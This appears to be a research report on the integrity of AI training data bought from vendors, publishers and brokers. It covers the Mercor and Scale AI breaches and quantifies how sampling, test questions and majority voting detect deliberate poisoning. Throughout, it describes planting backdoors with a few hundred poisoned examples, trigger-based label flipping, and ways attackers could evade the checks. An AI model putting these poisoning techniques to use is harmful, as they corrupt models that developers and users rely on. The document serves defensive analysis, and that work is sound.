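Mercor was the first of TeamPCP's victims to confirm a breach publicly, according to a log of the hacking campaign by the security training institute SANS (2026). On June 25, Mercor (2026) announced on its website that its investigation was complete and that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had had sensitive information affected. The first lawsuit alleged that more than 40,000 people were exposed. Both descriptions could be accurate, since 40,000 is 0.8% of five million.

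Mercor also said the effect on customer information was very limited, because many customers have contractors work on the customers' own platforms. This is plausible, and the arrangement would also have limited what an intruder in Mercor's systems could change. But Mercor did not say that all customers do this, and it gave its findings about each customer only to that customer.

In the same statement, Mercor claimed that all frontier labs had increased their work with it over the previous few months, but it did not name them. Two weeks later, Dina reported that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach. Both accounts can be true only if Meta had resumed working with Mercor or if Mercor did not count Meta as a frontier lab.

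### Did anyone alter the training data?

No one has publicly reported that the intruders altered any training data at Mercor. The company's statement and its letter to contractors describe stolen data, but neither mentions whether Mercor checked for changes. Mercor wrote that it had "quickly detected and blocked the activity", but based on the dates in its letter, the intruders could have been inside some of its systems for up to a week. Someone with the right permissions could have changed many files in that time.

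The intruders seem to have wanted money, which makes secret changes less likely. They used credential-stealing malware, Lapsus$ tried to sell what it had, and an extortion gang gains nothing from a backdoor that no one notices. However, these groups also trade in access, which could end up with someone who does want to alter a model. Krebs describes a contest in which TeamPCP offered $1,000 for the largest attack using its published malware, and quotes the security firm Dataminr's finding that TeamPCP intended to buy any useful access the entrants obtained.

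LiteLLM's developers handled the equivalent question about their software more openly. They compared more than 20 earlier releases with the source code in a separate store and published a digital fingerprint of each release that matched, so users could check their own copies. A data vendor could do the same only if it had kept an independent record of every item before the intrusion. Mercor has described new security measures, such as changing its access keys regularly and monitoring its systems around the clock, but has not described a comparison of this kind.

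The law gives vendors little reason to disclose tampering with their training data. US states require companies to notify people whose personal information has been stolen, which is why Mercor wrote to its contractors, but those laws do not require a vendor to announce that someone has altered a rubric.

### From stolen details to a second intrusion

In April 2026 a small group on the chat service Discord gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies, on the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, writes that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group then reportedly guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor.

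Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, and nothing suggests that it accessed training data. Still, if Bloomberg's account is right, people used information stolen from one vendor to help them misuse access at another within weeks. Similar information could help someone find where training data is stored.

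Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits over the breach by April 23, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. In August, Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, with offences connected to TeamPCP. The charges against the younger man include unauthorised modification of data, but Martin does not connect that charge with training data or name Mercor among the victims. The breach seems to have done only modest commercial damage, since Mercor's valuation still doubled by November.

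### Scale AI's open documents

In June 2025 Business Insider found that anyone with the link could open 85 of Scale AI's Google Docs, which contained thousands of pages of project material. According to Ticong's summary, at least seven confidential manuals for Google described weaknesses of its chatbot Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and gave contractors instructions for addressing them. Files for Meta included labelled audio clips for training chatbots to speak. Files for xAI covered at least ten projects, one of which had 700 prompts meant to improve conversation.

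Anyone with the link could also edit some of the documents, including files marked confidential and, according to contractors, some of the files about contractors. Ticong does not identify which customers' projects had editable files, so it is unclear whether an outsider could have changed, for example, the Bard manuals.

An outsider who changes a vendor's instruction manual could corrupt many labels without editing any of them directly. Suppose the manual tells annotators to prefer answers that admit uncertainty, and the outsider reverses that sentence. Every annotator who follows the manual will then mark the wrong answer as better, and a reviewer using the same manual will approve the work. A manager might soon notice such a blatant reversal, but a small addition to a long manual could go unnoticed for much longer.

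Someone may also have been able to tamper with the files about contractors. Scale's spreadsheets labelled people "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and one file was titled "move all cheating taskers". If managers relied on an editable copy, a banned spammer could have changed their own label. There is no report that anyone altered these or any of the other files. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly. Google Docs keeps a history of edits, so Scale could have checked for changes, but it has not published any findings.

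### Workers who hide who they are

A hostile organisation can also get someone hired. North Korean workers who take remote IT jobs under false identities are the best-documented example. In June 2025 the US Department of Justice announced searches of 29 suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states. At a laptop farm, an accomplice keeps employers' laptops running so that a worker abroad seems to be in the United States. The department said the workers had got jobs at more than 100 American companies. In another case, a court sentenced an accomplice in Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for a scheme that reached more than 300 companies.

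Most of these North Korean workers seem to want the salary, which helps fund their government, but some also install malware or steal source code. KnowBe4, a security training company, revealed in 2024 that it had hired a North Korean software engineer after four video interviews. The new worker's laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived. The FBI warned in January 2025 that such workers had stolen source code and demanded money for it.

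These well-documented cases involve software and IT jobs, not annotation, so a North Korean annotator remains a plausible risk without a confirmed example. Annotation would suit the scheme in some ways. Many annotators work from home on their own computers, which makes a laptop farm unnecessary, and the trade in borrowed accounts already supplies false identities. Average pay at Mercor is much lower than an American software engineer's salary, but the highest specialist rates are more competitive.

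An infiltrator in a vendor's engineering team would be more dangerous than one among its annotators, because an engineer might be able to change a whole delivery. North Korean workers are known to have obtained this kind of job. Checking annotators' identities would not keep such a person out, so the vendor has to check its own remote staff just as carefully.

### ByteDance's dismissed intern

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a model's training. The company sued the intern the following month for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, alleging that the intern had tampered with code. ByteDance said that the sabotage affected a research project and not its commercial models. It also said that online rumours of damage involving more than 8,000 graphics processors and losses of many millions of dollars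 were greatly exaggerated.

The case shows that someone inside an AI company may sabotage training even without a foreign government or criminal gang behind them. It is weaker evidence about purchased data, because the intern worked at the developer itself, had access to its training systems, and allegedly tampered with code. Interference that disrupts a training run also gives researchers a reason to look for a cause, whereas a run with a carefully planted backdoor finishes normally.

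### Owners and rival customers

A vendor's managers might also have a reason to treat one customer's data differently from another's. This became a practical concern in June 2025, when Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a stake of about 49% and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to help lead Meta's work on superintelligence. Scale was also working for several of Meta's competitors at the time. Ticong cites Reuters reports that Google and Microsoft were backing away from Scale, though neither had confirmed it. OpenAI had already been reducing its work with Scale for months, so the investment cannot have been its original reason.

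Scale insisted that nothing had changed. Its customers' most immediate worry was probably that Meta might learn their plans from the specifications they had given Scale. No one has publicly accused Meta or Scale of altering a competitor's data. Tampering would have been a bad risk, since discovery could have destroyed the business in which Meta had just invested $14.3 billion.

A vendor can also favour its owner without altering any data. It could assign its best annotators to the owner's projects and merely adequate ones to competitors' projects. Competitors would then get less useful data for the same price, but if both groups of annotators meet the written requirements, that data still has integrity in the sense used here and the vendor has broken no promise.

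Vendors without a large customer as an owner also have divided interests. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which compete with one another. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, an AI-training start-up in which its chief executive had invested. Dina called this a conflict-of-interest question. That is mainly a problem for Mercor's investors. Riley reported in November that Mercor plans to expand in evaluating AI agents for businesses, which gives its customers more reason for concern. Mercor would then sell training data to developers while helping other companies judge agents that may be built on those developers' models. It could make a customer's model look better by selling that customer tasks that resemble the evaluation, even if every task were sound.

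A vendor's interests can also be divided politically if it serves both American and Chinese developers. Surge AI reportedly does, and Mercor hopes to, according to The Information. Selling to both sides does not show that a vendor would sabotage either. The simplest risk is that annotators or managers carry what they learned on a project for one country's developers into a project for the other's. A government could also press a vendor to alter a foreign customer's data. Chinese developers have as much reason to worry about this as American ones, because the largest vendors are American and must obey American law.

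If a vendor sells the same graded tasks to two competing developers, a poisoned task would reach both. This discourages the vendor from poisoning its standard catalogue to harm one customer, but it does not protect exclusive or custom work, where only one developer sees the files.

### The record of deliberate poisoning

There is no confirmed public case of a vendor or annotator deliberately poisoning training data that it sold to an AI developer. The spam in Scale's work for Google came from people who wanted to be paid for little effort. The intruders at Mercor are known only to have stolen data, and ByteDance's intern allegedly tampered with code. Some artists deliberately poison their pictures with Nightshade, a tool that University of Chicago researchers released in 2024, but they target developers who take images from the web without permission, so no sale is involved.

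The lack of reported cases could mean that poisoning is rare, because an annotator has easier ways to make money and a vendor has a valuable business to lose. It could also mean that developers fail to detect poisoning or keep quiet about what they find. Publicity would embarrass the vendor and the customer, and might teach others how to poison data.

Whether many cases of poisoning could all stay hidden depends heavily on the chance that each one is exposed. If each case independently had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, ten cases would all stay hidden about 35% of the time, but 50 cases would do so only about 0.5% of the time. If the chance were one in a hundred, 50 cases would all stay hidden about 60% of the time. Nobody knows the real figure, and for a backdoor that passes ordinary tests it could easily be closer to one in a hundred.

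## Publisher licences and data brokers

Annotators and environment builders make data to order for a developer, whereas publishers sell text they produced for other readers, and forums sell posts that users wrote for one another. The buyer's specification may be little more than a list of titles and dates, which almost any genuine article would meet. The buyer therefore depends mainly on the other two claims that make up integrity, which concern where the text came from and whether it has been altered.

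### What a licensing deal delivers

A developer can receive licensed text as an archive, which is a one-off copy of older material, or as a feed, which delivers new items as they appear. Its software can also request individual items through an interface, while the publisher keeps the collection. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025), which documents 78 deals, reports that large buyers mostly pay fixed fees for time-limited access.

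In 2024, HarperCollins agreed to license selected older non-fiction books to an unnamed technology company. The company offered $2,500 a book to train a model on them for up to three years, according to Fortune (2024).

Newer deals often combine old and new material. Meta's agreement with News Corp lasts at least three years and is worth up to $50 million a year. It covers American and British articles, including archives, according to Mediaweek's *Meta to pay News Corp up to US$50m a year* (2026). Meta can use the articles for training and for retrieval, which means looking up text while answering a user's question. Amazon's 2025 deal with The New York Times also allows both uses. Amazon products such as Alexa can use summaries and short excerpts, according to Digiday. Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) notes that the deal excludes Wirecutter, the paper's product-recommendation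 site.

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, has sold different kinds of data to different AI developers. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* that the AP licensed its archive to OpenAI in 2023, agreed to supply Google with a real-time feed for Gemini, and sold Anthropic polling data for election night in November 2026. The polling data helped Claude answer questions that evening, and nothing published suggests that Anthropic trained on it.

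Google pays Reddit, the best-known forum company in this market, about $60 million a year, according to *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026). At the end of 2025, Reddit had $143.7 million of revenue still to come under long contracts, mostly content licences.

Outsiders see only parts of these agreements. Of the 73 deals that Jia and colleagues collected, 57 had no published price and eight had no named buyer. Condé Nast's deal with Meta became public because its departing chief executive mentioned it at an internal meeting (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). The terms that become public mostly concern price, duration and permitted uses.

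Training is becoming less central to AI content licensing, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). In November 2026 Yahoo became the first customer of a collective licence that pays publishers according to how an AI product uses their work, for example to check a fact or to display a passage (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). Bad text is easier to deal with in retrieval than in training, because a developer can stop retrieving a false article once the publisher withdraws it, but a model trained on the article has already learned from it.

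### Permission, origin and soundness

A licence normally covers the right to use the text, though a buyer might also expect proof that it came from the publisher and assurance that its content is sound. The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which licenses published text in Britain, advertises a training licence for generative AI. CLA calls the content high-quality, but the only guarantee its *AI Training Licensing for Businesses* describes is an indemnity against infringement claims.

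Publishers can also attach terms to their web pages in a format that crawlers can read. The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) defines five warranties that a publisher can give, covering ownership, authority to license, infringement, consent for personal data, and malware. None of them covers whether an article is accurate or whether a person wrote it. A publisher can also declare that it provides the text "as is".

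Proof of origin depends on how the developer gets the text. Reema Selhi, a witness before a UK Parliament committee, described the agreements that publishers and image banks were making as content deals rather than copyright licences. If a publisher sends files from its own servers, the developer gets good evidence of where they came from, even if neither side negotiated for it. Permission to use the text provides no such evidence on its own, because the developer may already hold a copy from somewhere else.

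A well-known mistake by Google shows that data can be unsound even when it is genuine and unaltered. In May 2024, Google's AI search summaries advised adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese in place. The advice came from a joke that a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier. Google had signed its licence with Reddit that February. The post was real and nobody had changed it, so a perfect record of its origin would not have made it good advice.

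### How licensed text can be wrong

Publishers' archives contain sponsored and syndicated text as well as their own journalists' work. In January 2013 The Atlantic ran an advertisement for the Church of Scientology in the form of an article, labelled as sponsored, and removed it within a day after complaints. If a publisher exports only the headline and body of such a page, the label can be lost, although there is no public report of this happening in a licensed dataset. Product journalism needs particular care because some publishers earn commission on what readers buy. Davies cites a consultant who thinks Condé Nast's product coverage could support Meta's shopping features.

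Syndication, in which one company supplies the same article to many publications, can put an error in several archives at once. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list in a supplement bought from King Features, a syndication company owned by Hearst. Only five of the 15 books existed. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list and not checked it. The Philadelphia Inquirer carried the supplement too, so a developer that licensed both papers could have received the invented books twice and mistaken the second copy for confirmation. Removing duplicates helps, but papers often cut or rewrite syndicated articles, which makes the duplicates harder to match.

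**Undisclosed machine-written articles.** In November 2023 Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated's website had published product reviews under the names and portraits of people who did not exist. The magazine's publisher replied that an outside company, AdVon Commerce, had supplied the reviews and assured it that people wrote them. The publisher was in much the same position as a developer that buys "human-written" answers from a vendor.

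The technology site CNET provides a rare count of how often machine-written articles contain errors. In January 2023 it reviewed 77 articles it had produced with an AI tool and corrected 41 of them. Models have improved greatly since, so the rate is weak evidence about articles written today, but the faulty originals may survive in any archive copied before the corrections.

**User posts.** A forum can confirm which account made a post, but it has much less information about who wrote it. In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum for debate, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly used AI accounts there for months. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. Reddit banned the accounts. Google and OpenAI both had licences to Reddit data at the time, but nobody has shown that the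 comments reached a licensee.

On Reddit's earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2025, chief executive Steve Huffman distinguished automated accounts from people who write with AI. He wants automated posts clearly labelled, but said that a person using AI is "still a human behind the prompt". That policy is reasonable for a forum, but a developer that pays for Reddit data to get human language needs comments written without AI, and Reddit has no sure way to identify them.

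Publishers sometimes rewrite an article without telling readers. In March 2016 The New York Times published a largely favourable account of Bernie Sanders's record in Congress. Within hours, editors had changed the headline and added sceptical passages without noting the changes. The paper's public editor criticised the changes. Both versions came from the Times, so a developer that receives either one has an authentic article but may not know which version it is. RSL has an optional field for the time of the last change, which would alert the buyer to a revision but not identify what was revised.

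Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an attacker who knows when Wikipedia will be copied can insert a false edit just before, so that the copy includes it even if volunteers soon remove it from the site. The same attack could work on a licensed forum that exports its archive on a regular schedule, though no such case is known.

On 31 May 2024 the Polish Press Agency's news service carried a false report that Poland would mobilise 200,000 men. The agency withdrew it, then had to withdraw a second copy. Polish officials said a Russian cyberattack was the likely cause. In September 2022 a hacker broke into Fast Company's publishing system and sent obscene messages to its readers through Apple News. An intruder's text can therefore pass automatically from a publisher into another company's service.

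Both intruders wanted to be noticed, and they quickly were. Someone trying to influence a model would do better to edit old articles that hardly anyone reads. Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents, which would be 0.025% of an archive of one million articles. If the publisher sold the archive a week after the edits, it would include them, and the publisher would in good faith describe the archive as its own. This attack is hypothetical. A continuing feed is exposed for longer, since an intruder can tamper with it at any point during the contract, but the publisher can also use it to send corrections.

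### How resale loses the origin

A broker sells data that other people collected, and an aggregator combines several such collections into one product. Suppose a forum exports its posts with an identifier, an account name, a date and a licence attached to each. The first buyer removes the account names to protect privacy. The second merges the posts with posts from five other forums and drops the identifiers and dates to make the files uniform. The third deletes duplicates, corrects the spelling and advertises the result as "12 million authentic conversations". Each company had an ordinary reason for its changes, but the last one cannot tell where a particular post came from or which changes were deliberate.

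These losses accumulate. If three companies in turn each kept a correct origin record for 80% of the items they handled, only about 51% of the items would still have one at the end. Jia and colleagues also argue that creators who receive nothing from later sales have no financial reason to keep records or police misuse. Only six of the 73 deals mentioned sharing revenue with creators.

The best measurements of these losses come from public datasets. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) describes an audit of 1,858 datasets in 44 collections that developers widely use to fine-tune models. Legal and AI specialists helped trace each dataset to its sources and compare its licence with the one listed. According to Jia and colleagues' summary of the results, more than 70% of the datasets had no licence listed, and more than half of the listed licences were wrong. On those figures, fewer than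 15% of the datasets had a correct licence on record.

The initiative's December 2024 follow-up covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, yet more than 80% of the material in the datasets came from sources that restricted commercial use. Dataset creators had often attached looser terms than the original sources did.

These audits examined licence records, so they cannot show how many items had been altered or attributed to the wrong author. But a collection that is missing its licence information is probably missing other facts about its origin. The audits covered datasets that anyone can download, and no comparable audit of commercial brokers' products has been published. Brokers have more reason to keep records, because customers pay them and can sue them, but they also have a reason to hide a weak claim to the data.

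### Scraped posts sold as a product

A broker's data may also come from scraping, in which software copies web pages in bulk, often against the site owner's wishes. In October 2025 Reddit sued SerpApi, Oxylabs, AWMProxy and the AI search company Perplexity. Reddit claimed that the first three had taken its posts from Google's search results and sold data to AI companies such as OpenAI and Meta, according to giga.law's *Reddit Sues Four Companies for Scraping Data from Google Search Results* (2025). PYMNTS's *Reddit Sues Perplexity Over Alleged Data Scraping* reports that Reddit also accused Perplexity of buying Reddit data from at least one of them. Reddit's chief legal officer called the trade "data laundering". Perplexity said it would fight for users' right to free and fair access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*.

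The lawsuit's claims are allegations, and accounts of them differ in detail. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) describes AWMProxy's alleged role as hiding the scrapers' identity and location, which is a different business from selling data. Reddit's most specific evidence is a test post that only Google's crawler could see. TechInformed reports that, according to Reddit, the post's content appeared in Perplexity's results within hours. If so, the text almost certainly passed through Google, but the test alone does not identify who collected it from there.

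Unlike a forum, a buyer cannot set such a trap for a reseller, because it does not control what the forum publishes. The buyer also cannot tell from the posts whether they were scraped, since a scraped post has the same words as a licensed one. It can compare a delivery with its own web crawl, and a large overlap would suggest that the broker is selling material the buyer already has. A broker could cheaply defeat simple matching by having a chatbot reword the posts, which would also turn human text into synthetic text. No public case of this is known.

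### The same posts by two routes

Suppose a developer wants 100,000 posts from a home-repair forum to improve its model's advice on wiring. The forum offers a direct licence, under which it will send the posts through its own interface with their identifiers and dates, and notify the developer of deletions. A broker offers the same posts for less in a single text file, with a statement that it obtained them lawfully.

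| What the buyer wants to know | Direct licence | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| Did the posts appear on the forum? | The forum confirms it by supplying them | The buyer can check only posts that are still online, unless the forum helps |
| Has anyone changed them since? | The buyer can request a post again and compare | A difference could be the author's edit, the broker's cleaning or tampering |
| Have users deleted any? | The forum sends notices | The broker may not know |
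| Did people write them? | The forum can examine accounts' behaviour, but cannot be sure | The buyer has only the text |
| May the buyer use them? | The forum can show the terms its users accepted | Every earlier seller must have had the right to sell |
| Is the advice safe? | Unknown | Unknown |

Purchased forum data can include posts that users have since deleted. Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, found that users had deleted roughly half of the submissions in three large advice forums, most of them within the first day or week. Reddit's policy bars licensees from using deleted posts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024), and Redact, a company that sells deletion software, quotes Reddit as saying that it notifies licensees of deletions "in real-time". These notices don't reach a broker's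 copy. Reagle recalls in *On TheoryOfReddit* that even Pushshift, a large independent Reddit archive that researchers relied on, had difficulty keeping up with deletion requests. Pixel Envy's *Reddit’s Partner Policies, Applicable to ‘A.I.’ Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts* questions whether anyone, even a licensee who is notified, can separate a deleted post from a model that has already trained on it.

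Deleted posts also make it easier for a dishonest reseller to hide changes. Suppose someone in the broker's chain alters 250 posts to recommend a dangerous way of wiring a socket. If that person chooses posts that users have since deleted, the buyer can compare every surviving post with the live site and find no discrepancy. Only the forum, or someone with an older copy, could expose the change. Digital fingerprints of the posts would allow the same check without the original text, but the forum would have to make them at export, before the first sale.

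The direct licence rules out the resellers as possible sources of that change, but not the forum's staff, its users or anyone who breaks into its systems. Anyone with an account can also post the dangerous advice without altering anything, and the forum will deliver it with a correct identifier and date.

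## Checking a delivery by sampling, test questions and repeated labelling

A buyer that doubts where its data came from can still check the data in three standard ways. It can have reviewers read a random sample of a delivery, mix test questions with known answers into the annotators' work, or give each item to several annotators and keep the answer most of them choose. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of paid online work, lists voting, agreement between workers and expert review among the usual ways to assess quality.

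Sampling comes from manufacturing, where it catches batches with too many defects. Test questions catch annotators who click at random or lack a skill they claim to have. Repeated labelling removes scattered mistakes, because two people seldom make the same mistake on the same item. Each check protects much less against poisoning than against careless work, because a poisoner's errors are rare, deliberate and sometimes coordinated.

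### Reading a sample

Suppose the contract for the bookkeeping order of 2,000 tasks allows errors in 2% of them. An accountant reads 100 tasks chosen at random and accepts the delivery if no more than five are wrong. A delivery with errors in 2% of its tasks would pass about 99% of the time, and one with errors in 10% about 5% of the time. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, explains how to choose the sample size and the error limit to balance the risk of rejecting good deliveries against the risk of accepting bad ones.

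The same plan would let almost any backdoor through. A few hundred poisoned examples in a large delivery are far below a 2% error rate, and a reviewer who found one would count it as one of the five permitted errors. The permitted number of deliberately tampered examples has to be zero. Many plant-health agencies apply that rule to the most dangerous pests, according to the International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), a standard for inspecting imported plants.

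Even then, a clean sample does not prove that the delivery is clean. Suppose k of a delivery's N items are poisoned, and reviewers read n items chosen at random. Any one poisoned example has a chance of n/N of being in the sample. If a reviewer who reads it recognises it with probability r, the chance of catching it is r·n/N, and the chance of missing it is 1 − r·n/N. The attack goes unnoticed only if reviewers miss all k examples, and the chance of that is about

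(1 − r·n/N)^k

This is approximate because it treats the k examples as independent, but it is very close for large deliveries. Nuclear inspectors use a similar approximation when they look for falsified items, and *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that their approximation requires at most three more samples than an exact calculation.

The table applies the formula to a delivery of 100,000 items, 250 of which are poisoned. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with that many documents in their experiments.

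| Chance of recognising a poisoned example (r) | Chance that a sample of 1,000 misses the attack | Items to read for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | About 1,200 |
| 0.5 | 29% | About 2,400 |
| 0.1 | 78% | About 12,000 |
| 0.01 | 98% | More than the delivery contains |
| 0 | 100% | No sample is large enough |

Reading 12,000 items at ten minutes each would take 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work. The last row matters because some poisoned examples have no signs a reader could recognise.

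Since the formula depends only on the product of r and n, doubling the chance of recognition helps as much as doubling the sample. Spending 30 minutes on an item instead of three is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the reviewer more than ten times as likely to recognise poison. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination* (Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann) describes how nuclear inspectors can combine many quick measurements with a few precise ones. A developer could similarly have reviewers skim most of its sample and give a small part to specialists.

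The calculation's weak point is that nobody knows r, the share of poisoned examples that reviewers catch. ASTM (2023), an industrial standard on what a sample with no defects can show, allows a correction for inspectors' mistakes only if the error rate is reliably known. A developer can estimate r by slipping its own poisoned examples into the data under review and counting how many the reviewers catch, but the estimate holds only for the kinds of poison the developer thought of.

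The formula also assumes that reviewers have an independent chance of spotting each poisoned example, which may be too optimistic. Suppose all 250 examples follow one pattern, and there is a 10% chance that the reviewers know to look for it. A sample of 1,000 misses the attack 8% of the time if they know and every time if they don't. The overall miss rate is then about 91%, and reading the entire delivery would reduce it only to 90%. Lu and colleagues similarly distinguish between random and systematic measurement errors, and treat systematic errors as the more cautious assumption.

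### How to draw the sample

The plant-health standard warns against always inspecting the same percentage of a shipment. To detect a 1% infestation with 95% confidence, inspectors need 258 units from a shipment of 1,000 and only 298 from one of 100,000. But if a backdoor needs nearly the same number of poisoned examples whatever the size of the dataset, reviewers do need to check a fixed percentage. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned items, they must read about 1.2% of the delivery, or about 120,000 items out of ten million, even if they recognise every poisoned item they read.

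Reviewers can read far fewer examples if they sample each vendor's delivery before the developer mixes it with other data. If a small vendor hides 100 poisoned examples in a delivery of 2,000, reviewers who recognise any poisoned example they read need to check about 59 for a 95% chance of catching one. Once the delivery is part of a combined dataset of 100,000, they need to check about 2,950.

Reviewers should also sample individual items from across the delivery rather than read whole files, because poisoned items may be clustered. Suppose the 100,000 items arrive in 1,000 files of 100, and the 250 poisoned items are all in three files. A reviewer who reads ten files chosen at random checks as many items as in a random sample of 1,000, but has a 97% chance of missing all three poisoned files.

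The International Plant Protection Convention recommends dividing a shipment into groups and sampling every group when pests may be clustered. Training data can naturally be grouped by annotator. Suppose 500 people each wrote 200 items, and two of them wrote 125 poisoned items each. Reading two items from every annotator, instead of 1,000 items chosen at random, cuts the chance of missing all the poison from 8% to 2%, if the reviewers recognise all the poison they read. If they recognise only a tenth of it, the chance is near 77% with either method. Grouping also depends on the vendor's records of who wrote what, which are unreliable when annotators use borrowed accounts.

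### Test questions

A test question shows whether an annotator answers correctly when they don't know they are being checked. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of test questions should be the square root of the number of labels an annotator provides. Someone who labels 1,000 comparisons would answer about 32 test questions.

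The 32 test questions are enough to expose a spammer, because an annotator who clicks at random gets about 16 right, while one who is right 90% of the time gets about 29. Test questions also measure whoever is doing the work now, unlike the entry trials that the buyers interviewed by Rothschild and colleagues often relied on.

Suppose an equally skilled attacker labels 950 of the 1,000 comparisons honestly and flips the labels on the other 50, whose questions contain a trigger. The developer doesn't know the trigger, so the test questions don't contain it, and the attacker also gets about 29 right. An attacker who flipped 5% of labels at random would get only about one more test question wrong. The score measures skill and care on ordinary items, and an attacker may have both. The developer may even give more work to an attacker who scores well.

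Annotators who write their own questions can evade test questions, because they know that a question they have just written is not a test. In the data that Rando and Tramèr poisoned, the annotator who wrote each question also ranked the answers to it, so a test question could not have replaced a poisoned one. Test questions are also harder to use for demonstrations. A developer can ask an annotator to answer a known question, but someone then has to judge the answer, because many answers could be right.

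Annotators can also learn to recognise the tests. *Deep Bayesian Trust* (2018) points out that buyers pay for answers they already have, and that test questions leak when everybody gets the same ones. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, showed that a group of workers can exploit the limited number of test questions. For example, if each ordinary item goes to three people, workers who compare the items they received will know that any item four of them have seen is a test. They can then answer the tests carefully and the other items however they like.

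*Deep Bayesian Trust* proposes a cheaper way to test workers. The buyer first checks a few workers with ordinary test questions, then uses those workers' other answers to check more workers, and so on. This would work well against laziness, but an attacker who passed the first round would supply some of the answers used to check other workers.

### Majority voting

Repeated labelling doesn't require anyone to know the right answer in advance. Suppose three annotators label each comparison, and each label is corrupt with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is corrupt if exactly two labels are, which has a probability of 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has a probability of p³. Together these make

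3p² − 2p³

If each annotator independently has a 5% chance of giving a corrupt label, a majority vote of three will be corrupt 0.725% of the time. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, voting would reduce the number of corrupt labels from 5,000 to about 725, at three times the labelling cost. With five annotators per comparison, about 116 would remain.

Taking the majority of three votes per item would push the corrupt share well below the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed to plant a general backdoor in the finished model, though not below the 0.5% that reversed their reward model when the trigger was present. To corrupt 5% of the majority decisions, attackers would have to supply about 13.5% of all labels.

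Voting is also better than test questions at stopping triggers. Honest annotators see the same question, including the trigger, and pick the better answer, so they can outvote an attacker without knowing about the attack. The Anthropic dataset did not use voting because a single annotator per question had already given good results.

### When votes are not independent

The formula fails if one person casts several of the votes or several voters share a motive. Suppose 500 annotators cast three votes on each of 100,000 comparisons, so that each annotator casts 600 votes, and two of them are working together. If a computer assigns the work at random, the two will both vote on only two or three comparisons. If annotators can pick tasks from a shared queue, the two can take the same 600 comparisons and outvote the third annotator on every one.

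One person with several accounts can do this alone. Requiring three different accounts to label each item gives no protection against such a person, and the trade in annotator accounts makes the requirement cheap to evade.

A majority vote among three annotators gives less protection if they share a supervisor, who can tell all three to prefer the worse answer. Suppose the vendor gives each comparison to three members of one team, and 5% of comparisons go to teams whose supervisor has done this. The majority is then corrupt in 5% of cases, compared with 0.725% if the annotators were independent and each had a 5% chance of casting a corrupt vote. If only a fifth of comparisons go to single teams and the rest go to independent annotators with that same 5% risk, the overall rate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.725%, or about 1.6%, which is more than double the rate with full independence.

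Shortcuts taken without malicious intent also raise agreement between annotators. If three annotators ask the same chatbot which answer is better, they will usually agree, and the buyer may take their agreement as a sign of quality. High agreement can mean that the annotators are right, that they are copying each other or that they used the same source.

A developer can make the votes more independent by assigning items at random and choosing voters from different teams, or better still from different vendors that share no subcontractors or annotators.

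### Why nobody can outvote a written answer

Voting requires annotators to choose from the same few options. If three annotators each write a demonstration of how to answer a tenant's question about a deposit, the developer gets three different texts, with no majority and no way to average them. It will probably keep all three because it paid for them. If one is poisoned, it enters the training data alongside two clean texts that do not mention its trigger.

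The developer could ask other annotators to vote on whether each text is acceptable. That would remove wrong or harmful answers, but each voter, like the reviewer in the sampling formula, can reject only the problems they recognise. The annotator in the earlier example who always recommended a friend's accounting software gave correct answers, so three honest accountants would probably approve every one.

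The same applies to training environments. Several engineers can vote on whether a grader looks right, but the vendor delivers one grader for each task, and an independent second version would cost about as much as the first.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

A majority vote gives a careless annotator the same weight as an expert. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how reliable each observer is without knowing the right answers. It starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote. It then counts how often each annotator agrees with those guesses, recalculates the answers with more weight on the annotators who agreed more often, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

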